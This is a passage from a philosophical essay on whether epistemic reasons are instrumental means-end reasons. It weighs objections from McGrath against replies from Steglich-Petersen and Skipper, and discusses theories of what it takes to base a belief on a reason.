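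The fourth step has a small problem. As worded, the principle uses the probability that the belief would be true if Ana held it. This is normally just the probability that the picnic is off, because her opinion has no effect on the weather. But some beliefs help to make themselves true. Suppose a tennis player has a 40% chance of winning her next match, given her present evidence, and the chance would rise to 60% if she believed she would win. The principle uses the 60%, so it gives her a better reason to believe she will win than her present evidence seems to supply. Steglich-Petersen expects the principle to need some fine-tuning, and this is one place where it does.

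### How strong the reason is

The simplest formula that fits Kolodny's principle multiplies the weight of the end by the probability that the means would achieve it. The formula isn't part of the principle, it is a simplification, and the weights below are invented, but it makes the consequences easier to see.

Ana is cooking for thirty people, so her reason to want the truth about the picnic has a weight of 9. Her only evidence is a forecast, which makes it 60% likely that the picnic is off. Ben is only bringing a salad, so his reason to want the truth has a weight of 6. But he has spoken to one of the organisers, which makes it 90% likely that the picnic is off.

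| | Weight of the end | Probability that the picnic is off | Reason to believe it is off | Reason to believe it is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 60% | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 | 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 |
| Ben | 6 | 90% | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |

McGrath grants that the account makes stronger evidence give a stronger reason as long as the end stays the same. If Ben had seen only the forecast, his reason to believe that the picnic was off would have had a strength of 3.6, and it would have risen to 5.4 after he spoke to the organiser. McGrath's objection concerns people who want the truth to different degrees. On this account, Ana's reason is exactly as strong as Ben's because her greater need for the truth makes up for her poorer evidence, but McGrath thinks that the person with weaker evidence has a weaker reason to believe. If we raised the weight of Ana's end to 10, her reason would be stronger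 than Ben's. Needing the truth badly gives her a good reason to ring an organiser, but it is hard to see how it improves her case for believing what the forecast suggests.

McGrath refers readers to Steglich-Petersen and Skipper for a response. They start from a puzzle that they credit to Andrew Reisner. Practical reasons seem to have no limit to their strength, since a prize of $1,000,001 gives you slightly more reason to do something than a prize of $1,000,000. But reasons to believe do seem to have a limit. If you already know that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, more evidence about the streets gives you no more reason to believe they are wet.

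Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that the strength of an epistemic reason depends on both the evidence and the weight of the end. Evidence can't make a belief more than certain to be true, but there is no limit to how much reason someone might have to want the truth, so epistemic reasons, strictly speaking, have no upper limit. They seem to have one because we usually take the end for granted and attend only to the evidence. The same answer applies to Ana and Ben. When we judge that Ana has the weaker reason, we are right that her evidence is weaker (60% against 90%), but we leave out the weight of the end.

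This explains how someone could make such a mistake, but it doesn't show that McGrath has made it. He describes one person as wanting the truth very much and the other as caring much less, and he still judges that the first has the weaker reason. If the judgement came from overlooking the end, it should fade once somebody pointed the end out, but it doesn't seem to.

### Reasons to believe the opposite

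Ana's end is to have a true belief about *whether* the picnic is off, so if it is on, she would achieve this end by believing that it is on. The rule therefore gives her a reason for that belief too, with a strength of 3.6. Ben also has one, with a strength of only 0.6.

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept this, however small the chance. They compare it with buying a lottery ticket. If you want to be rich, the tiny chance of winning gives you a tiny reason to buy one, though the price may well outweigh it. Ben has a tiny reason to believe that the picnic is on, and we overlook it because his reason to believe the opposite is so much stronger. They deny that this makes the evidence contradictory. Each of the two beliefs Ben might form has some chance of being true, even though his evidence doesn't raise the probability of both.

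The result is still odd because the rule gives Ben a small reason to believe that the picnic is on, even though nothing he has heard suggests that it is. He has this reason only because his evidence that the picnic is off is less than conclusive.

The opposing reasons do help the instrumentalist with McGrath's objection. Ana's reason to believe that the picnic is off faces an opposing reason of 3.6 and Ben's faces one of only 0.6, so on balance Ben has the better case. Perhaps we are noticing this when we say that his reason is stronger. But if we raise the weight of Ana's end to 24, she has reasons of 14.4 for the belief and 9.6 against it, and the difference is 4.8, the same as Ben's. We could avoid this by comparing ratios, since Ana's reasons stand at 3 to 2 and Ben's at 9 to 1 whatever the weights of their ends. But then the ends make no difference to the comparison, and we are comparing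 only the evidence, as McGrath thought we should.

Steglich-Petersen raises another difficulty. The truth can be more useful on one side of a question than on the other. For example, it helps much more to know that the last train leaves at ten than to know only that it doesn't. Suppose that the first truth is worth 9 and the second is worth 2, and that your evidence makes it 30% likely that the train leaves at ten. If we weighted each belief's probability by its usefulness, you would have a reason of 2.7 to believe that the train leaves at ten and a reason of 1.4 to believe that it doesn't, so you would have more reason to believe the less likely thing. The problem is worse in a lottery, since it would be worth a fortune to know that a certain number was the winning one.

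Steglich-Petersen's solution is to posit a single end, having a true belief about whether the train leaves at ten, which either belief could satisfy. The usefulness of one answer adds to the weight of this end, and the whole weight counts towards both beliefs. In the example, the belief that the train doesn't leave at ten gets 70% of the weight, however large it is, and the opposite belief gets 30%.

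He argues that the benefits of believing one answer must be able to give you a reason to find out which answer is true. You have more reason to want the truth about whether your diet is healthy than about whether your neighbour owns more blue socks than brown. The practical benefits of knowing seem to explain this, and any particular benefit comes from believing one answer or from believing the other. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but he also accepts that the usefulness of believing an answer gives you a separate reason to believe it, which he classes as practical. So evidence alone decides between opposite beliefs only because he counts as epistemic just those reasons that come from wanting to know whether something is so.

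### Suspending judgement

Ana could also suspend judgement. If her only end were to have a true belief, she would do better to believe that the picnic was off even if the probability were only 51%, which most people would call rash. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper therefore add the end of not having a false belief. William James pointed out that the two ends conflict, since the surest way to believe every truth is to believe everything, and the surest way to avoid error is to believe nothing. Someone who suspends judgement on a question avoids a false belief about it but also forgoes a true one.

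Suppose that avoiding a false belief matters twice as much as having a true one. Ana's ends then have weights of 18 and 9, and Ben's have weights of 12 and 6. If the picnic is off, believing that it is off achieves both ends, so we add the weights and multiply by the probability that it is off. This gives 27 × 0.6 = 16.2 for Ana and 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 for Ben. Suspending judgement is certain to achieve the end of avoiding error, but achieves only that end, so it gives 18 for Ana and 12 for Ben. Ana should therefore suspend judgement, and Ben should believe that the picnic is off.

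More generally, let T be the weight of having a true belief and F the weight of avoiding a false one. Believing has more support than suspending judgement when the probability exceeds F/(T + F), which is two-thirds in this example. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, so caring more about the question as a whole doesn't entitle anyone to believe on weaker evidence. McGrath could still object that Ana's and Ben's reasons for believing tie, but the tie no longer has the worrying consequence that they should believe the same thing.

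This reply works only if avoiding error matters more than having the truth. If they mattered equally, the threshold would drop to one half and Ana should believe. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper say that the extra concern about error is surprisingly hard to defend, and point out that many other theories of rational belief need it too.

With this assumption, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper can also deal with an apparent difference between belief and action. If you like cake and ice cream equally, you may have either, but if two equally good studies point in opposite directions, you may not simply choose which to believe. They reply that some choices about action are like the case of the two studies. Suppose two closed boxes are each as likely to contain something unhealthy as something healthy, and avoiding unhealthy food matters more to you than eating healthy food. Then you should leave both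 boxes alone.

The threshold can still move if a mistake would do more harm but the benefit of being right hasn't grown. In a standard example, Hannah sees long queues at the bank on a Friday and remembers that it was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago. If little depends on it, it seems reasonable for her to believe that the bank will be open tomorrow. If she will probably lose her home unless she pays in a cheque by Saturday, the same evidence seems too weak. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge or rational belief pragmatic encroachment. Steglich-Petersen thinks instrumentalists can explain it easily, since avoiding error matters more to Hannah when her home is at risk. But the explanation is an advantage only if the effect is real, and many philosophers doubt that it is. They will see the moving threshold as another case in which instrumentalism gives practical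 concerns too much influence.

### Going through a general policy

Kornblith's account starts from a more general end, a practical reason to have beliefs that fit the evidence. McGrath asks how this could give anyone a reason to hold a particular belief, and suggests that it might work like a reason to wear a seat belt. He has good reason to be someone who always wears one in a moving car. When he moves his car a few metres from his drive to the quiet street, he feels some pressure to put the belt on, although the trip is perfectly safe. His general reason seems to have given him a reason in this case.

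His first objection to this account is that a policy gives too weak a reason on any single occasion. The policy is the only thing in favour of wearing a belt on the drive, and the reason it gives is so weak that a little discomfort might outweigh it. Evidence that rules out a belief is a far stronger reason to give it up, and plausibly a conclusive one, so its force can't come from a policy in this way.

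A policy would give a stronger reason if breaking it once meant losing it for good. McGrath accepts this but thinks such cases are rare. The force of the evidence also doesn't seem to depend on anyone's habits, as the case of the dying Max suggested.

McGrath's second objection concerns the character of these reasons. He contrasts the trip from the driveway with a trip on I-95, the motorway between Philadelphia and New York. If someone asks why he wears a seat belt on the first trip, "because I'm in a moving car" is not much of an answer, since the car is going only a few metres and there is no traffic. He would naturally say that he always wears one and that it is a good habit. On I-95, the danger of the road is a sufficient reason to wear one.

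The man who thought his cat was outdoors is more like the one on I-95. If someone asks why he changed his mind, he will mention his wife's remark and seeing the cat on the bookshelf. It would be odd for him to add that he generally tries to follow the evidence, or that true beliefs tend to be useful.

An account that starts from one particular question avoids the objection from strength, because the man may have a good deal of reason to want the truth about where his cat is. It handles the objection from character only somewhat better. The end now concerns this cat, but it is still an end about what the man believes, and McGrath observes that his reasons seem to be about the evidence, not his beliefs. Like the person at the window, he wouldn't mention that end if asked for his reasons, and Steglich-Petersen and Skipper need to explain why nobody would.

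### The end that goes without saying

Their explanation is that talk about reasons for belief is elliptical, meaning that speakers leave out something their listeners can supply. We often do this when we talk about action. If you tell a friend not to climb a cliff without a rope because she might fall to her death, your warning gives her a reason only if she has, or ought to have, the end of staying alive, but it would be silly to mention that end.

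In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper make a similar point about economic reasons. We say that someone has an economic reason to do whatever would help clear her debts, but the fact that an action would help doesn't favour doing it unless she also has reason to get out of debt. In the same way, they hold that evidence on its own is not, strictly speaking, a reason to believe something. On their account, when people say that there is "conclusive reason" to believe something, they mean that there is conclusive evidence for it, and so a strong reason to believe it given that there is reason to want the truth.

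This would explain why epistemic reasons seem not to vary with our ends. People mostly think and talk about questions on which they have at least some reason to want the truth, so in nearly every conversation the end is already in place and the participants only have to settle what the evidence shows. That doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so if we speak as though the evidence were the whole reason, the reason will seem independent of our wants too. Sharadin's point that we hardly ever meet exceptions supports this explanation, because people would start mentioning the end if they often had to ask whether it was there.

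If this is right, the end should come up when somebody questions it. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think it does. If an acquaintance started reciting endless trivial consequences of things you already know, you would be entitled to object that you don't care. They take this objection to mean that you have no reason to believe those consequences, just as you might reject advice about how to achieve something you have no reason to achieve.

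But "I don't care" could also mean that the subject isn't worth your attention, and a comparison suggests that it often does. Suppose a friend says you have reason to leave by nine because the last bus goes at quarter past. If you tell her that you are staying the night, she will agree that you have no reason to leave by nine. Now suppose she tells Kelly that Bertrand Russell was right-handed and shows him a photograph of Russell writing. If Kelly says he doesn't care, she may apologise for boring him, but she won't agree that he has no reason to think that Russell was right-handed. If both reasons depended on an unstated end in the same way, she ought to agree in both cases that there is no reason.

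Steglich-Petersen and Skipper consider a related worry, that there would be something wrong with you if your acquaintance's list left you with no new beliefs. They answer that people tend to form beliefs in response to evidence without deciding to. This tendency mostly serves us well, because we often have reason to want the truth, though it unfortunately also gives us trivial beliefs. But automatically believing something on seeing the evidence doesn't show that people are responding to a reason.

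On this view, Kelly and someone writing a biography of Russell could look at the same photograph and come to believe in exactly the same way that Russell was right-handed, even though the biographer has a reason for the belief and Kelly has none. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper say that their account of elliptical talk doesn't settle what people can base their beliefs on, so they leave open whether the biographer's reason to want the truth plays any part in her belief.

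## What it takes to do or believe something for a reason

To decide whether the biographer's reason to want the truth about Russell plays any part in her belief, we need to know what it takes to believe something for a reason. We also need to know what part an end plays when somebody acts for a reason, because the instrumentalist says it plays the same part in belief.

### Reasons as causes

Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* gives an example in which he has several reasons to take his umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella makes a decent walking stick, and it goes well with his outfit. Suppose he takes it only because it goes well with his outfit. What makes that the reason he acts on, when the others are just as good or better?

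In 1963 Donald Davidson answered that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. In this case, the cause would be the belief that the umbrella suits the outfit, together with the desire to look stylish. Causal theories like this now dominate work on belief as well as action. The reason can either produce a belief or sustain one that already exists, as a rope holds up a hanging plant.

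But reasons can cause actions and beliefs in freakish ways. The man who scalded his leg after seeing Sylvia is one example, and Blake-Turner gives a similar one about action. Diana drafts a furious reply to an irritating email, with no intention of sending it. The thought of how good it would feel to let the sender have it makes her finger tremble so much that she clicks "send". That pleasure was a reason to send the email, and thinking about it caused her to send it, but she didn't send it for that reason. Philosophers call routes like this "deviant causal chains". A causal theorist has to say that the reason must cause the action or belief in the right way, and then explain what the right way is.

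Kevin McCain proposes that only a belief's direct causes can be reasons for it. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief about the leg only through the dropped tea and the pain, so it wasn't a reason for that belief. But this rules out too much, because we often reach conclusions in stages. Suppose a detective infers from a muddy boot that the gardener was in the house, and from this that he lied. On McCain's theory, the boot isn't among her reasons for thinking that he lied. McCain can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that her conclusion still depends on the boot even though it isn't based on it. This reply is consistent, but most people would say that the boot was one of her reasons.

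Direct causes can also be of the wrong kind. Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, describe someone who is outside on a cold day, wants to get warm, and believes that she will find a way. Her desire might be decent evidence that she will, since she can usually satisfy such desires, and she might believe it on that basis. Or she might believe it simply because she wants it to be true. The desire directly causes the belief in both cases, so the difference between good reasoning and wishful thinking must lie in how she treats the desire.

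John Turri adds a different condition, that the reason must cause the belief in a way that shows one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. In his example, a neural malfunction makes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The malfunction shows no cognitive trait of Wilt's, so the lettuce isn't his reason. Kurt Sylvan objects in *Epistemic Reasons II* that a bad connection between thoughts could be part of someone's settled character. She might know about the connection, think the two thoughts are unrelated, and be trying to break the habit. It is hard to accept that one of these thoughts is her reason for the other.

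### Believing that the reason is a good one

Perhaps the missing condition is the person's own opinion of the reason. On doxastic accounts, I base a belief on a reason if I also believe that the reason is a good one for holding it.

Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer makes this view attractive. Everyone thinks the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He can see that the argument is sound, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge even though it doesn't cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed, and said that if the lawyer holds his belief only because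 of the cards, he doesn't know that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. Many philosophers side with Goldman, and the case looks much like that of Miss Not, who had good evidence at the trial and didn't use it.

In other cases, the further belief is present but isn't enough. The encyclopedia describes Ezekiel, who believes whatever the leader of his cult tells him. When the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this, but he doesn't thereby come to base his belief that it is Tuesday on his belief in God. In a case from Blake-Turner, Chun remembers driving a long way yesterday after filling up the car. Today Chun sees that the tank is half empty and recognises this as evidence of a long drive. Chun's belief about the drive may still be based only on the memory.

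Requiring the further belief seems too demanding as well. A small child can believe that her father is home because she hears his key in the door, without any opinion about what is evidence for what. Some philosophers reply that she needs only a direct awareness that the sound supports the belief, like being aware of thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". This requirement is easier to meet, but it is less clear how such awareness differs from simply responding to the sound.

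Ru Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines the two ideas by requiring that a reason cause the belief, and that it do so because the person believes that it supports the belief. This handles the Sylvia case, since nobody thinks that seeing her is evidence of a sore leg. It also handles Chun's case, since Chun's opinion about the fuel gauge doesn't make the gauge cause the belief. But Ye has to explain how the belief about support has its effect, and an old puzzle suggests that this will be hard.

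### What the Tortoise said

The puzzle comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue in the journal *Mind*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to accept this too, provided Achilles writes it down as a further premise, C. He now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise has him add that as D. Months later they are still adding premises. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and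 expects several million more.

Achilles goes wrong at the start by agreeing to treat the link between the premises and the conclusion, Z, as another premise. Each addition gives the Tortoise something else to accept, but he still fails to draw the conclusion from what he accepts, and adding premises can't replace that step. To reach Z, a reasoner must at some point simply move from what she accepts to Z.

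Carroll was writing about what could compel someone to accept a conclusion, but Titus and Carter think the same problem affects theories of basing. Suppose the person at the window believes that it is pouring, but her belief that the picnic is off is based on her horoscope. She could also believe that the rain is a good reason to think the picnic is off and still rely on the horoscope. If we then require her to connect that further belief with her conclusion, and explain the connection as yet another belief, the same problem arises again, and we have started a regress like Carroll's.

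### A dilemma, and Neta's way round it

If an implanted device made the Tortoise believe Z whenever he believed A and B, he would have the right belief but wouldn't have drawn it from the premises. Titus and Carter call such a mechanism a "widget" and use it to argue that theories of basing face a dilemma. If a theory describes basing in neutral terms, such as one state's causing another, a widget could satisfy the description. If it adds a belief or principle that links the reason to the conclusion, it requires too much of ordinary thinkers and risks Carroll's regress.

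Adam Leite tries to avoid the regress by treating the belief that a reason is good as a background condition instead of a premise. Titus and Carter ask what the belief does there. If it merely triggers the conclusion, it works like a widget, and if the person must see how it bears on the conclusion, she seems to need another belief. Paul Boghossian says that the reasoner follows a rule, and that nobody can analyse rule-following any further. This avoids the regress but leaves the difference between reasoning and what a widget does unexplained.

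In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta approaches the problem through how a belief can lose its justification. In his example, So-Hyun sees a dog and believes it is a Chinese Crested because she remembers what that breed looks like. If an eminent statistician then assures her that her evidence doesn't support this conclusion, her belief is no longer justified, even though she has no new reason to doubt her memory and no evidence that the dog is another breed. Neta calls this "side defeat" because it undermines the link between her reason and her belief without counting against either one in itself.

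He argues that neither a further belief nor a disposition can explain it. Suppose So-Hyun learns that people who see correctly what their evidence supports usually have a disorder that stops their beliefs from responding to it. She can still think that her evidence supports her belief, but she should no longer trust the belief, so the problem isn't her opinion about the evidence. The problem also can't be just that she has reason to distrust a disposition to move from this evidence to this belief. She might have that disposition but reasonably think she was relying on a different one, and then criticism of the real one would seem to her to have nothing to do with the dog.

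Neta concludes that when a person believes something for a reason, she picks out in thought the connection between her reason and her belief as something that justifies the belief, and that the connection holds because she does so. He compares this with saying "I pronounce you husband and wife", which creates the marriage it describes. In *The Basing Relation*, Neta (2019) puts the view in terms of dispositions. The person exercises a disposition to respond to her reason, and part of what makes it that exercise is that she represents it as justifying her. He thinks this needn't exclude children, since anyone who can wonder why the chicken crossed the road has the required concept, but he isn't sure about infants.

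Titus and Carter object that So-Hyun's representation could itself be part of a widget. Neta can answer that, on his view, the connection wouldn't exist if she didn't represent it, so no separate mechanism produces it. But this answer relies heavily on the comparison with marriage. Laws and customs explain how saying a few words can make two people married, whereas nothing so familiar explains how thinking of a connection between two of my mental states could bring it about.

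### Treating something as a reason

Sylvan suggests that to act or believe for a reason, a person needs only to treat something as a reason, which doesn't require the concept of a reason. A cat can treat a bird as prey without having the concept of prey. Blake-Turner explains treating something as a reason in terms of dispositions. If I treat the dark clouds as a reason to believe that it will rain, I will tend to mention them when someone asks why I believe it, and to give up the belief if I find out the clouds were smoke.

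Having the right disposition isn't enough. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a fragile vase falls on the floor and shatters, but only because a demon who dislikes seeing fragile things hit hard surfaces blasts it at the moment of impact. The vase was disposed to shatter and did, but not because it was fragile. Similarly, a person's belief must come from her disposition to treat something as a reason, not merely fit it. A sceptic will say that this is the problem of deviant causes again. Sylvan responds by starting from competences, which are roughly skills, like an archer's skill at hitting targets. He takes the idea of a performance that shows a skill as given, without analysing it further. He admits that this is a drawback, but thinks it is worth accepting because we need the same idea to understand knowledge, perception and action.

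Titus and Carter also appeal to competence. On their account, to base a belief on a reason is to use something one thinks in aiming to know something else. They compare this with the gymnast Simone Biles crossing a beam. She attends to the feel of the beam and shifts her weight accordingly. Her sensitivity to the task lies in how she does this, and she needs no extra thought about what crossing a beam requires. The Tortoise lacks this sensitivity, and another premise won't give it to him. The account is least informative about bad reasoning, where Titus and Carter accept that it can be unclear whether someone is using a thought at all.

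They even class basing with things we do by doing something else, such as hailing a cab by raising a finger. They distinguish this view from instrumentalism, the idea that rationality is a matter of taking means to our ends, though the two sound alike. In their view, aiming at knowledge is part of what it is to believe anything, so nobody could have a belief without that aim, whereas a person might not have the ends that instrumentalists appeal to.

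None of these philosophers has a complete analysis that the others accept, but they largely agree about what to expect of people who act or believe for a reason. Their agreement is enough for us to examine a case in which the reason depends on an end.

### Running for the nine o'clock train

Nadia has a meeting in Leeds at noon. At five to nine she sees the station clock and starts to run, because her train leaves at nine. The departure time is her reason for running, and her goal is to be in Leeds by noon.

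Nadia's end explains why the departure time matters to her. The man who sells coffee by the platform knows everything about the train that she does, but he doesn't run because he doesn't share her end. Her end also explains why she runs for this train and not the one to Hull, and why she might not run if the ten o'clock would also get her to the meeting on time.

For her to be running in order to get to Leeds, that end has to make the departure time count in favour of running, and she has to run because of that. It isn't enough for the end to cause her to run. Suppose she is so anxious about the meeting that she panics when she sees the clock, bolts across the station and happens to end up on the right platform. Her wanting to be in Leeds has made her run, but she isn't running in order to get there, just as Diana wasn't sending her email in order to enjoy it.

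If a friend asks why she is running, Nadia will probably say that her train leaves at nine. She won't mention Leeds unless the friend asks why she can't take the next one. She doesn't need to state her end until then, but she can as soon as she is asked. People can be wrong about their reasons, though. Bondy and Carter report that someone under pressure to justify a belief may discover a good reason that she hadn't been relying on until then. So Nadia's answer is good but fallible evidence of what she was running for.

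Now suppose she gets a message that the meeting is off, and she has no other business in Leeds. She slows to a walk. She still knows that the train leaves at nine, but this no longer gets her to run. If she kept running, we would look for some other end, such as seeing a friend on the train. She would also stop running if the board showed a half-hour delay, even though she would still want to be in Leeds.

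Nadia doesn't have to be thinking about Leeds as she runs. Her end of being there by noon makes her someone who runs on learning that the train is about to leave. Adding premises to her reasoning, such as that she wants to be in Leeds by noon and that anyone who wants this should run, would not guarantee that she runs. Somebody could accept those premises and the timetable and still stand by the clock, as the Tortoise would.

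### Acting out of habit

Habitual actions are harder to fit to this description. In Bondy and Carter's example, Jane brews coffee every morning because it wakes her up, usually without thinking about that reason. They say she still acts for that reason, and that she probably wouldn't make the coffee without it. Titus and Carter make a related point about someone who puts a cake in the oven, sets a timer and takes a nap. She is baking a cake even while she is asleep, because she is ready to do what the cake requires when the timer goes off.

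Suppose Nadia takes a job in Leeds and catches the nine o'clock train every weekday for six years. She hurries to the station thinking about last night's television. The job still explains why nine o'clock matters to her, since she ignores it on holiday, and she could tell anyone who asked where she was going and why. So far, the habit makes no difference to whether she acts for a reason.

But now she leaves the job on a Friday, and the following Monday she finds herself halfway to the station, though she no longer has the end that the journey served. Ends still matter to habitual action, since if someone asked why she was going to the station, she would laugh, say it was habit, and turn round. We should expect a person who acts for an end to stop once she notices that she no longer has it, which may take a while if she isn't paying attention.

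A retired baker might still get up at four, even though he realized long ago that he has no bread to make. His old job explains how he got the habit, so it is a reason why he gets up at four, but he no longer gets up for that reason.

If evidence gives us means-end reasons, people who believe something on good evidence should resemble Nadia. These are the marks to look for when a person does or believes something for a means-end reason:

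1. Her end explains why the fact she responds to matters to her. Someone who knew the same fact but had no such end, and no other reason, wouldn't respond to it in that way.
2. If someone pressed her to say why, she would mention the end, provided she could put it into words.
3. If she gave up the end and noticed that she had, she would stop, unless she had some other reason to go on.

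## The basing challenge, and the reading on which the believer has the end in view

Nadia runs in order to be in Leeds by noon. If instrumentalism is right, the person at the window is doing something similar when she concludes from the rain that the picnic is off, and so is the real estate agent when she concludes from the financial statements that her client can't afford the house. McGrath argues that instrumentalists do a poor job of making sense of this.

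He presents instrumentalism as the view that epistemic reasons belong to "a familiar and unmysterious type of reason". If that type is so familiar, instrumentalists should be able to tell us what the end is doing when somebody believes something on good evidence. We can set out the challenge in six steps:

1. People regularly base their beliefs on epistemic reasons, as the person at the window and the agent do.
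2. If instrumentalism is right, someone has an epistemic reason to believe something only if she has, or has reason to have, an end that believing it would serve.
3. When someone does something for a means-end reason, her end plays a part in her doing it for that reason.
4. So if instrumentalism is right, an end plays a part whenever someone bases a belief on an epistemic reason.
5. In ordinary cases, such as those of the person at the window and the agent, no end seems to play such a part.
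6. So instrumentalism does a poor job of accommodating the way people base beliefs on epistemic reasons.

McGrath gives the two cases and states the first two premises and the conclusion. Steps 3 to 5 are a reconstruction of the reasoning from those premises to the conclusion.

The conclusion is fairly modest, because instrumentalism could be true even if it fits badly with our picture of how people form beliefs. An instrumentalist could say, for example, that the person at the window has a means-end reason to believe that the picnic is off but doesn't believe it for that reason. This would be a problem for the view, because the person at the window would then be no better off than Miss Not, the juror who had good evidence and didn't use it.

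Instrumentalists are more likely to question step 3. As Worsnip defines their view, facts about epistemic reasons hold at least partly in virtue of our goals. This is a claim about what makes the rain a reason, not about what has to go on in anyone's mind. A driver has a legal reason to stop at a red light because of a law she may never have heard of. But means-end reasons don't seem to work like this. The man who sells coffee at the station also knows when the train leaves, but the departure time is Nadia's reason for running and not his, because she is going to Leeds. So it is fair to look for an end that plays a role in the picnic case too.

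### Looking for the end

Let's call the person at the window Maya, and say she was going to bring the sandwiches. Her neighbour Tom isn't invited and doesn't care whether the picnic takes place, but he knows as much about it as she does. If they both look out at the rain and think of the picnic, they will both conclude that it is off. Maya's interest makes her more likely to think of the picnic, but once they are both thinking of it, her interest seems to make no further difference. Nadia's end, by contrast, accounted for the whole difference between her and the coffee seller.

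The agent's case is harder because checking the statements is an action, and she does it to find out what her client can afford. But suppose a bored colleague who can read a balance sheet glances at the open file on her desk. He will reach the same conclusion, though he has no wish to know anything about the client. The agent's end explains how she got the evidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why she drew that conclusion from it, since he drew it too.

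If Maya says that it's pouring and someone asks what the rain has to do with the picnic, she will give him more evidence, such as that nobody wants to sit on wet grass or that the organisers promised to cancel if it rained. By contrast, when someone pressed Nadia about the departure time, she mentioned Leeds. Maya might mention the sandwiches, but only if he asked why she was interested in the picnic, which is a different question from why she thinks it is off.

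Suppose Maya's boss rings and tells her she has to work on Saturday. She no longer cares whether the picnic takes place, but she still believes it is off. Likewise, if the agent's client takes his business elsewhere, the agent will still believe he couldn't have afforded the house. Nadia, by contrast, slowed to a walk when she heard that her meeting was off.

An instrumentalist can reply that running takes effort, whereas a belief persists without any. Nadia stops running when she hears the news, but she doesn't throw away the ticket she bought that morning, and perhaps Maya's belief is like the ticket. This reply is reasonable, so we should look at how the belief begins. Suppose that the boss rings first and the rain starts afterwards. Maya looks out, remembers the picnic and realises that it must be off. If her belief is like a ticket, she bought it when she already knew she wouldn't make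 the journey.

Willoughby replies instead that people who lose one end still have many others. An accurate belief might help Maya later, for instance if a friend rings that evening to ask about the picnic, and forming it takes her very little effort. This may show that Maya still has a means-end reason to believe that the picnic is off. But McGrath's challenge is about the reasons for which people believe things. For Maya to believe for Willoughby's reason, the chance that the belief will be useful must play some part in her believing it, and she hasn't thought about that chance.

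Neta's example of So-Hyun and the dog suggests another test. In the version he presented at Minds Online, someone called Adede has also told So-Hyun that the dog is a Chinese Crested, but she believes it only because she remembers what the breed looks like. Neta considers a proposal about what makes this so. It starts from the claim that if she got evidence that Chinese Cresteds don't typically look like this dog, it would typically be rational for her to become less sure of her belief. If she had been relying on Adede's word, doubts about her memory needn't have affected her belief in the same way.

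If Maya finds out that the water on the window came from a neighbour's hose, she should think again about the picnic. If she finds that she has stopped caring about the picnic, she has nothing to reconsider. Nadia, however, should reconsider her running if she learns either that the train is late or that the meeting is off. Steglich-Petersen can accept the verdict about Maya, because he holds that people may believe whatever they have adequate evidence for, whatever their ends. He could add that Neta's proposal is for distinguishing between reasons, and that an end is a condition for having a reason rather than a further reason. Even so, we can usually tell when a person has lost such a condition, since losing her end made Nadia stop running, whereas Maya's loss of interest in the picnic makes no difference to her.

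### Believing as a means

The most direct way to give the end a part in Maya's belief is to say that she has it in view. On this end-in-view reading, she treats believing that the picnic is off as a means to having a true belief about it, just as Nadia treats running as a means to getting to Leeds. If we spelled out her thinking, it would go like this:

1. I want to have a true belief about whether the picnic is off.
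2. Since it's pouring, I would very probably have one if I believed that it is off.
3. So I'll believe that it is off.

Instrumentalists don't have to accept this reading, but it is the natural one to try first because it takes the comparison between belief and action literally. It also ensures that Maya believes for her means-end reason, which other readings can easily fail to do.

A case in Bondy's (2012) *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality* shows how. A man who hates coffee brews some because he wants a dark liquid to use as pretend motor oil. He may do everything that someone who wanted good coffee would do, but Bondy points out that we can't judge his action rational or irrational as a way of getting good coffee, because that isn't his goal. Similarly, believing what the evidence supports may be an excellent way to get true beliefs even if nobody does it for that purpose.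 An instrumentalist who says that Maya has the end in view doesn't face this gap between serving an end and aiming at it.

Some thinking does take this form. In a symposium on Syndicate about his later book, Bondy distinguishes believing something from accepting it. Belief involves a feeling that the thing is true, or a disposition to have that feeling, and we can't control our feelings directly. To accept something is to be willing to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, and Bondy thinks we can decide to do this. For example, a doctor who has to start treatment before the test results arrive needs a working diagnosis, and she settles on pneumonia because it is the likeliest. She adopts the diagnosis as a means to an end, mainly to have something to act on, and she can do this while feeling quite unsure that the patient has pneumonia. Maya, by contrast, thinks that the picnic is off and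 isn't adopting this as a working assumption.

### What people say

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper point out that nobody bothers to mention an end that goes without saying, which would explain why Maya doesn't mention hers. But it should still make sense to state such an end. Nadia can say that she is running in order to get to Leeds, and the agent can say that she is reading the statements in order to find out what her client can afford. If the agent added that she had concluded that he couldn't afford the house in order to have a true belief about it, nobody would understand what she meant.

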